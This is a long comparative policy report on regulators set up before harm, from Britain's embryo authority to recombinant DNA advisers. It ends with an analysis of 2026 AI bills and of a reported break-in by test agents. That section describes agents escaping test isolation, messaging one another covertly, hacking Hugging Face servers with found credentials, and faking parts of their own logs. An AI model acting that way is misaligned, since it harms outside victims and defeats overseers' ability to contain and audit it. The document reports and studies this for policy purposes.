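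The Council also wants Parliament to deal with embryo models, clusters of stem cells that imitate an embryo. They are unregulated in Britain except by a voluntary code published in 2024. The Council proposes defining them separately from embryos and banning their implantation. Treating them as embryos would be simplest, but the Council says a similar reading of the law has effectively halted such research in Australia.

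In a June 2026 debate (Hansard, 2026), the government said it had no time to amend the Act in the current session of Parliament. Winston said that the HFEA had been important in its day but was "no longer fit for purpose". He described a colleague who gave up embryo research after a harsh inspection, although the laboratory had changed nothing since a glowing inspection the year before. Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, defended the authority and asked for a draft bill. Winston and Deech, who both have long personal histories with the authority, agreed that the law needs to change. Parliament has amended the Act substantially only once, in 2008.

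Other countries still copy the 14-day limit. In November 2026, the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to pass a law that allows scientists to create embryos for research, which Britain has permitted since 1990. The law doesn't allow them to keep the embryos beyond 14 days (Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026)).

### Australia's Gene Technology Regulator

Australia created a regulator for genetically modified organisms before any was known to have caused serious harm there. From the 1980s a committee of scientists had reviewed experiments and field trials, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. In 2000, while the government was preparing a law, waste from a trial of modified canola was found at an open rubbish tip in South Australia. Nobody was hurt, but the incident made the committee's lack of power obvious. Parliament passed the Gene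 Technology Act that December, and it took effect in June 2001.

The Act forbids any work with a GMO unless the work falls into a permitted category. Low-risk laboratory work needs approval from an institution's own safety committee. A field trial or commercial release needs a licence from the Gene Technology Regulator, a single official whom ministers cannot direct on individual applications. The Regulator publishes a risk assessment, consults the public before allowing a release and can send inspectors. Serious offences carry up to five years in prison.

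An experiment that became public in January 2001 shows how hard the Regulator's job can be. Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile had added a gene to mousepox virus, and the altered virus unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. A licensing officer would probably also have approved the work, because the scientists themselves had not foreseen the result. A licence does at least ensure that someone has inspected the containment before any unexpected result occurs.

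The Regulator has approved many field trials and commercial crops, and seems to have refused very few applications outright. This may be because applicants withdraw weak proposals or design them to pass, or because the Regulator asks too little of them. In 2003 it licensed genetically modified canola after finding it as safe as ordinary canola. Several states then banned the crop for years to protect their export markets, which the Act does not let the Regulator consider. Most of the resistance to the technology therefore came from state governments, using other powers.

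Australian governments have reviewed the gene technology scheme several times. Since 2019 it has excluded organisms made by cutting DNA and letting the cell repair the break without supplying new genetic material, because similar changes occur naturally. Critics saw this as deregulating by changing a definition. It was also a sensible use of experience, because a regulator that never narrows its scope will spend much of its time on products that have proved safe.

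### Canada's agency without licences

Canada prepared for longer than Britain and ended up with much less. A royal commission studied reproductive technology from 1989 to 1993 and recommended a national regulator. A bill lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the 1997 election, and the Assisted Human Reproduction Act passed only in 2004. It banned human cloning, changes to genes that children would inherit, and payment for eggs, sperm or surrogacy. It also created the agency Assisted Human Reproduction Canada to license clinics and research.

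The agency opened in 2006 but never issued a licence, because the health ministry had to write the detailed regulations first and mostly stopped work on them after Quebec challenged the Act in court. Under Canada's constitution, the provinces regulate hospitals and medical practice, while the federal Parliament makes criminal law. Federal lawyers argued that the whole Act was criminal law, with licences as exceptions to its prohibitions.

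In December 2010 Canada's Supreme Court split four to four, with the ninth judge agreeing partly with each side. The outright bans that Quebec had not challenged stayed in force, as did some restrictions on payment and consent. The court struck down most of the licensing system for treatment and research because it saw it as the regulation of medicine. The government closed the agency in 2012.

The agency was already failing when the ruling ended it. It had gone four years without the regulations it needed, and several board members had resigned. Even so, the constitutional problem was foreseeable, and ministers could have negotiated with the provinces before building a national licensing system. Australia's federal government did this for gene technology by signing an agreement with the states, which then passed matching laws.

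The Canadian bans remain, but with no specialist inspectorate to look for violations, the government has rarely enforced them. The best-known case ended in 2013 with a $60,000 fine for a consultant who had paid surrogates and egg donors.

### American clinics and Chinese gene editing

A United States board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research five years before Britain had such a proposal, but the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that it never became law. The board lapsed before approving any project. Kheriaty, in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, a submission opposing such research, explains that federal rules still required the board's approval, which blocked funding until 1993. Since 1996 Congress has forbidden the use of federal money to create or destroy embryos for research. Private laboratories can work without federal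 money, so the United States, despite strong opposition to embryo research, has controlled some of it less than Britain has.

Federal oversight of fertility clinics is thin. A 1992 law requires them to report their success rates, but the main penalty for refusing is that the government publishes the clinic's name. The FDA makes clinics test donors for infections, and professional societies issue guidelines. States license doctors, and some add rules of their own. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to create babies from genetically modified embryos, which blocks mitochondrial donation without any review of its merits.

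Accidents have not led the United States to create a federal regulator. In 2009 a Californian woman gave birth to octuplets after her doctor had transferred twelve embryos, and the state later took away his licence. In March 2018 storage tanks failed at clinics in Cleveland and San Francisco on the same weekend, damaging thousands of eggs and embryos. Both events were sudden and famous, and the tank failures had clear victims, but debate in Congress over any bill about embryos quickly turns to abortion. Warnock's committee faced the same danger, and the 14-day limit on embryo research helped it find a majority between the two sides.

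China changed its law after the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden this since 2003, but the rules carried no criminal penalty of their own. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and confirmed that a third baby had been born.

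In 2020 the legislature made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The health authorities had published broader draft rules on new biomedical techniques in February 2019, but the final regulation took effect only in May 2026. It requires researchers to register clinical studies and obtain approval before offering a technique to patients. The government gave these powers to existing health authorities instead of founding a new body. Officials had correctly identified the danger in the 2003 rules, so the births mainly exposed the lack of penalties and inspection.

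### How early each of them was

| Law | Already in use or already done | What the law still came before |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1990 | Twelve years of IVF births, and research on embryos | Cloning, gene-edited babies and embryos grown past 14 days |
| Australia, 2000 | Modified crops, grown commercially since the 1990s | Any known serious harm from a modified organism |
| Canada, 2004 | Two decades of IVF births | Cloned or gene-edited babies |
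| China, 2020 | Three gene-edited babies | Wider use of the technique |

Britain was late to regulate fertility treatment. By 1991 thousands of women had undergone it, and some had lost babies in multiple pregnancies that stricter limits might have prevented. Britain acted early on the experiments the public feared most, regulating them before anyone had carried them out. People who believe that an embryo is a person will reject this classification, because for them the serious harm began when scientists destroyed the first embryo, and the 1990 Act licensed research that destroyed more.

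With that reservation, the HFEA meets the four conditions for a successful anticipatory body better than any other institution considered so far. Australia's Regulator also came before serious harm, and it received binding powers and has kept them, but it has less of a record of using them against applicants' wishes. Canada's bans came early, but its agency never had working powers. China passed its criminal law in response to harm, though the law may prevent much more.

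The HFEA probably benefited from being created when IVF was already in use. Clinics needed licences from its first day, their fees have paid for most of its work, and its inspectors gained experience in ordinary laboratories long before anyone asked to edit an embryo. A body responsible only for cloning and gene-edited babies would have had almost nothing to inspect in 1991, and would have been harder to justify keeping when ministers were looking for public bodies to abolish in 2010.

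## Why bodies set up before harm usually advise

Governments that act before serious harm often start by appointing advisers, and some stop there. Britain's embryo authority replaced a voluntary body, and Australia's Gene Technology Regulator replaced a committee that could not punish anyone who ignored it. The British and American AI institutes test models only when companies agree. Recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms, can help explain this pattern. The United States and Britain faced the technique at about the same time, before it had hurt anyone, but gave their advisers different legal backing.

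### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A biologist at another laboratory called to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. Soon afterwards a newly isolated enzyme made it far easier to splice DNA from different organisms.

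In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to appoint advisers on the risks. NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

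About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how lawyers spent the third evening explaining the scientists' legal liability if something went wrong. One lawyer suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the scientists' rules. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

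The next morning they voted to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier. The precautions included physical barriers and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium. NIH's new committee met for the first time the following day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

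### Rules for people who took federal money

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set out four levels of physical containment, the highest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. The committee only advised, and NIH's director made the decisions. NIH could withdraw funding from researchers who broke the guidelines, and other federal agencies soon applied them to research they funded. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines.

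Accounts differ on why companies mostly complied with the NIH guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says federal agencies compelled them to, but Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), a briefing for Congress, says most chose to. Johnson is more likely to be right, because the FDA did not announce until December 1978 that it even intended to propose regulations.

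In early 1977 a law seemed likely. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that federal legislation would eventually control the research. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills over two years. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in April 1977 and then rewrote it. His version cleared committee but never reached the Senate floor. In 1978 a simpler House bill also failed to reach the floor. It would have applied the guidelines' safety rules to everyone for two years and let federal officials inspect laboratories, impose fines of $5,000 and ask courts to stop prohibited work.

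In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for the House subcommittee behind the simpler 1978 bill, Zimmerman gave two reasons why the 1977 bills failed. They contained so much administrative detail that they kept attracting amendments, and many scientists misunderstood what the law would do. The 1978 bill left out most of that detail and failed anyway, which counts against the first reason. Zimmerman also expected a fight over whether cities and states could set stricter rules. Universities lobbied for a single national standard, and environmental groups lobbied against it.

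Scientists were also changing their minds about the danger. In June 1977, participants in a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. That month, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Researchers had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, but Berg and others who had first raised the alarm now thought they had overstated it. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that enthusiasm for a law declined steadily as scientists appealed to Congress.

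NIH then relaxed the guidelines in stages. From January 1979 it exempted many experiments and required less containment for others. In 1980 it eased the rules for the standard laboratory strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Two scientists proposed turning the remaining guidelines into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a rival plan that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

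### Britain's notification rule

Britain set up its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976 to examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and advise on precautions (Hansard, 1976). The group could not forbid an experiment, but from 1 August 1978 anyone planning genetic manipulation had to notify the authorities, regardless of who funded the work.

The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already let ministers make regulations to protect workers and the public, so they did not need a new act of Parliament for this. In Hansard's *Genetic engineering and manipulation*, the education secretary, Shirley Williams, said a licensing system would be premature until the government had seen how notification worked.

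| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers appointed | October 1974 | 1976 |
| Legal basis of the rules | Conditions on federal funding | Regulations under a general safety law |
| Who had to comply | Recipients of federal money | Everyone doing the work, from August 1978 |
| Main duty | Follow the containment rules | Notify the authorities |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | Prosecution |

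### Why the advisers did not get more power

Before a disaster there are no victims or bereaved families to demand a stronger regulator. The American bills fit this explanation, since there were no injured people to argue for them once the evidence became reassuring. The committee's later history also fits. It reviewed its first gene therapy trial in 1989, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. Young reports in a trade publication for clinicians that the committee gained more authority over such research after a patient died in a trial in 1999.

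But governments can impose binding rules before anyone is harmed. No accident preceded Britain's notification rule or a city ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Harvard and MIT suspended some of their research in Cambridge while an eight-member citizens' board studied the danger. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under standards slightly stricter than NIH's.

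Officials may instead find the harm too uncertain to write a standard for, or to justify the cost of one. The first half of this explanation fails for recombinant DNA. NIH had a detailed standard by 1976, and Zimmerman says that the congressional disputes were never about replacing it. The second half does better. If a law costs C a year, and reduces by p the yearly chance of an accident that would do damage L, it pays for itself when:

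p × L > C

If a law would cost $10 million a year and an accident would do $1 billion of damage, the law would be worth its cost only if it cut the yearly chance of an accident by more than one percentage point. In 1975 nobody could rule out a reduction that large, but after the Falmouth workshop few specialists would have defended such a figure. This helps to explain why Congress lost interest. It does not explain as well why NIH initially chose guidelines, since those also made laboratories pay for expensive precautions.

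Advisers are also quick to appoint. NIH could create its committee and attach conditions to its own grants without a vote in Congress, while every bill on the subject failed. Yet American officials could have bound everyone without a new law, because the Public Health Service Act let the health secretary make enforceable regulations to control the spread of disease. According to Zimmerman, the administration reviewed this power for two months and concluded that using it would be legally sound. Officials decided against it partly because it might set a precedent for regulating many other activities. British ministers were willing to rely on a similarly general law, so the lack of binding American rules was partly a choice.

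Industries sometimes resist binding rules until they need the public's trust, which is why the early American airlines asked for regulation. But the most prominent opponents of the DNA bills were university scientists, and they did not oppose every law. Universities wanted a law that would protect them from stricter local rules, but Kennedy's bill allowed more of those rules than they liked. British embryologists later backed a licensing law because Parliament might otherwise have banned their work. American geneticists already had guidelines they found acceptable, so they did not need the bills to pass.

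Rivalry between agencies is the weakest explanation. NIH preferred to run the scheme itself, and the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it also funded. But a committee of federal agencies recommended a new law in 1977, and Fredrickson personally endorsed the House bill the next year. Serious quarrels came later, after five agencies set up a committee in 1986 to coordinate their biotechnology rules. Within a few years, the EPA was refusing to attend its meetings.

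NIH therefore most likely began with advisers because they were easy to appoint. Congress probably went no further because the danger came to seem smaller and most laboratories were following the guidelines anyway.

### What becomes of advisory bodies

Some advisory arrangements lead to binding ones, as happened with the embryo and gene technology regulators. Britain's rules on genetic manipulation also became binding, without an accident to prompt the change. *The Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989* (1989) included provisions on risk assessment, and medium-risk and high-risk laboratory work now needs the consent of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, *GMOs and the law*). In each case the government gave the powers to a new or existing regulator rather than to the advisers. This was sensible, because scientific advisers often use the technology they are judging.

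Other bodies continue to advise. A scientific committee still writes detailed guidance for British laboratories that work with modified organisms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Legislation Summary, University Requirements and Guidance*. Like the NTSB, the committee can influence safety without giving orders because a regulator works alongside it.

Advisers are also easy to abolish. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes the loss of a committee that had advised American health officials on preventing hospital infections. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, counts 75 advisory committees that the health department ended in 2025, about a quarter of the total.

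The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee lost its review role more gradually. In 2016 NIH narrowed the criteria for sending gene therapy trials to the committee, and only 1 per cent of trials met them after that. In April 2019 NIH stopped asking it to review individual trials, saying that the FDA and local committees already did so. NIH kept the guidelines in force but renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and told it to advise on new biotechnologies more generally.

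In May 2025 the renamed committee's members learned that NIH was closing it, and the Center for Genetics and Society carried a report that their last meeting would be that autumn. But in September, NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) announced the committee's re-establishment. Its previous charter, which NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* reproduces, dated from June 2023 and would have expired in June 2025 unless renewed. NIH may therefore have re-established the committee only to let it hold a final meeting.

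### Learning first, or putting off regulation

Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law partly because officials could revise them more easily as scientists learned more. The first version needed revision because, as he concedes, the molecular biologists who wrote it had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have seen how unlikely an epidemic was. A statute that fixed the same precautions would have been harder to correct. The 1838 steamboat Act, for example, made crews follow a mistaken rule about safety valves.

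In practice, the guidelines hardly changed for two and a half years, although Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months. NIH had not included a procedure for changing them, and opponents demanded hearings and environmental reviews. The House bill of 1978 would have let the health secretary revise the rules by regulation and quickly exempt harmless experiments. A rule's flexibility may depend more on having a good procedure for revision than on whether the rule is legally binding.

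Advice can also make regulation seem unnecessary. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* says that the federal bills failed partly because the guidelines worked so well. The lack of a law did no known harm, because recombinant DNA proved much safer than people had feared. But Fredrickson argued in 1991 that nobody should judge Asilomar by the absence of the feared hazards. If the danger had been real, a company not bound by the guidelines could have caused an accident.

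Britain's notification rule partly met both concerns. It left the details to advisers, and the authorities learned about private work as well as public. American companies did not have to tell NIH anything, and they had reason not to, because NIH had limited power to protect trade secrets. A 1980 Senate bill would have required them to report their work to the health department, but Congress did not act on it.

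If an early body's main purpose is to learn, someone needs the power to find out who is using the technology and how. American controls on dangerous pathogen research still depend mainly on federal grants, nearly fifty years after Congress first considered extending the DNA guidelines to private laboratories.

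## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt. Members of Congress already had AI safety bills in draft, and national elections were less than four months away. The break-in is therefore a useful test of how much a shock can advance regulation when proposals are ready.

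### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

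That isolation had already failed during training in May. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents with tasks they could not complete began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software, and by 26 May some were reaching the internet through it. One team noticed both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, although its security leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

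The next day, the agents found another way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They used login details they had found exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July.

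The test's designers had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had worked out how to produce a flag without breaking into the program. But in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces reasoning in which one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

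Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. The company reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents had copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. They had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, another hosting service.

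Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of agents during testing, and they broke into other organisations' systems. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) refers to several tests that summer in which agents took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident disclosed by a leading developer had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

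### An investigation by invitation

METR could investigate the break-in only because OpenAI invited it, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR praises the company's openness and says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it worried the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not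 have to draft its report with future invitations in mind.

The evidence was also less secure than aircraft wreckage. The agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small faked passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but their account of motives depends more on the AI agents' reading.

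### Bills that were already in draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the bill most closely associated with the break-in, but its draft is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the break-in public. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The break-in cannot explain why they wrote the bill, though it may have hurried them and it brought the bill a great deal of attention.

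The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers, which include a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

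The FRONTIER Act is older still, having grown out of a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Safety groups attacked the draft because it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

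The sponsors introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), dated 21 July, already describes this power. OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in that same day, so the sponsors are unlikely to have added the power in response.

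| Measure | Earliest text or announcement | Main power or duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft published 4 June | Commerce could suspend a model | In House committees, with a rewrite under way |
| Anthropic's proposal | Framework in June, draft bill by November | Commerce could ask a judge to halt a model | Private draft, not introduced |
| Illinois law | Signed 6 July | Safety audits for developers | Law |
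| AI Kill Switch Act | Text stamped 13 July | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | In a House committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Security standards, voluntary for most organisations | Proposed in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | A pause until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |
| California laws | Signed in early autumn | A state process for validating AI auditors | Law |
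| SAFE AI Act | Outline published 19 November | Fines and emergency authority to stop a model | No bill text yet |

Anthropic's draft bill came after the incidents, but it puts the framework the company published in June into legal language. The government could act only if it could foresee that a model would soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. A judge would protect companies against arbitrary orders, but might be slow in an emergency. The bill would also override some state laws, so Anthropic stands to gain from it.

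Supporters of older proposals used the incidents to revive them. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced in 2025, which would create a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their claim that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. Twenty organisations made a similar argument in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and asked for mandatory standards written by the government. These senators and campaigners were acting as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also helped them by warning publicly in September that AI might threaten humanity's survival, so the break-ins were not the only reason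 for the new interest.

### A pause until there is an agency

Most of the federal proposals would give powers to existing departments. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the exception. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, has also proposed an independent AI safety agency.

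The Sanders-Casar bill would require AI companies to stop advanced work until Congress had created a regulator. This would give them a strong reason to want one quickly, just as the threat of a ban gave British embryologists a reason to support licensing. The rule on commercial spaceflight takes the opposite approach, letting companies fly passengers before the FAA can set standards to protect them.

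The pause could last much longer than the sponsors intend. Canada's fertility agency took two years to open after its law passed and never issued a licence. An agency could also meet the condition for ending the pause while lacking the staff or technical knowledge to do its job. The outcome would depend on how precisely the law defined what the agency must be able to do before work could restart.

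### Would the bills have prevented the break-in?

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, much as Copeland's early drug bills might not have prevented the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The act covers systems that a developer offers to others, and incidents are reportable only if they happen outside "structured testing". The break-in began during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never released. This is further evidence that the sponsors did not write the bill with the break-in in mind.

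The FRONTIER Act would apply to models a company uses internally, but its emergency power requires a catastrophic risk. The June draft defined this as a foreseeable and material danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of passwords and code would probably not have met that definition.

An emergency order would also have come too late, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. A duty to report smaller failures would probably have been more useful. If a 15-day deadline had applied to the unauthorised internet access of 26 May, officials would have heard about it by 10 June, a month before the attack. But someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognise the incident as serious, which the people in charge of security did not do at the time.

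Some of the later texts seem to address what happened in July. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced eight days after METR described agents altering their own records, calls for standards on tamper-proof logs. But the standards would mainly concern organisations that deploy agents, and only federal contractors would face pressure to follow them. The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without permission.

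Trahan has since begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require companies to report more kinds of safety incident, and would require disclosure and audits when they use AI to help build new models. The incidents probably contributed to these changes, but the Democrats' election victory gave Trahan another reason to want a stronger bill. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

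### The White House accord

The Trump administration had set out a voluntary approach before the break-in. In June the president ordered federal agencies to offer pre-release reviews of new frontier models. But that month the Commerce Department also issued binding export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could therefore stop some uses of a model under existing law, although Congress had not designed export controls to oversee safety tests.

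On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement using the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

- internal controls on models during training and use, including controls to stop them hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
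- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

The accord explicitly covers training and hacking, so it fits the Hugging Face break-in better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. But companies joined voluntarily, and nobody can fine them for breaking their promises. The accord also offers no incentive like the accident insurance planned for members of the nuclear industry's inspectorate. It leaves legislation for later, suggesting only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time."

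On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers and others and write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. This report classes it as an advisory body because it coordinates federal policy but has no announced authority to give orders to developers.

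Trump argued against binding rules in a social media post on 14 September, which Solender links to. He said strong regulation could bankrupt the industry, AI and data centres would bring enormous economic growth, and China would do nothing to slow its own companies. He also dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said more mildly that Congress should not smother American innovation.

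Trump's argument about China is weak as he stated it, because China already requires many AI services to pass a security assessment before release, though its rules barely address catastrophic risks. Johnson's concern deserves more weight, since Peltzman's study of American drug launches before and after 1962 suggests that strict rules can keep useful products off the market. But the bills with emergency powers mostly apply to a few very large developers, and reporting incidents would cost them far less than the drug trials Congress required in 1962.

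### The elections, the veto and the committees

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) finds that candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The vote seems to have been about these concerns rather than runaway agents. Congress could pass several AI laws in response without giving anyone authority over a dangerous model.

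Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Even if Trump is willing to sign, most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and with 56 seats the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk.

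Democrats are also divided over who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the party's Senate leadership, supported a joint one. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that the incoming committee chairs were noncommittal. In the House, some incoming chairs lobbied against a special panel to protect their own committees' authority. Schumer won the leadership contest on 1 December without saying whether he supported a select committee.

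Different committees also control the two leading House bills. The AI Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the other bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. A similar rivalry between departments delayed the first OSHA plan. The choice between Homeland Security and Commerce would probably fall to the House leadership, which Lieu joins in January as chair of the Democratic caucus. He wants his own bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, because otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

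Each party is also divided over whether states should be able to add their own rules. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on matters such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite and the SAFE AI outline would set a federal minimum and let states go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) shows that this approach has at least one Republican supporter, Celeste Maloy of Utah. A similar dispute helped delay the oil spill bills before 1990.

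### Binding powers so far

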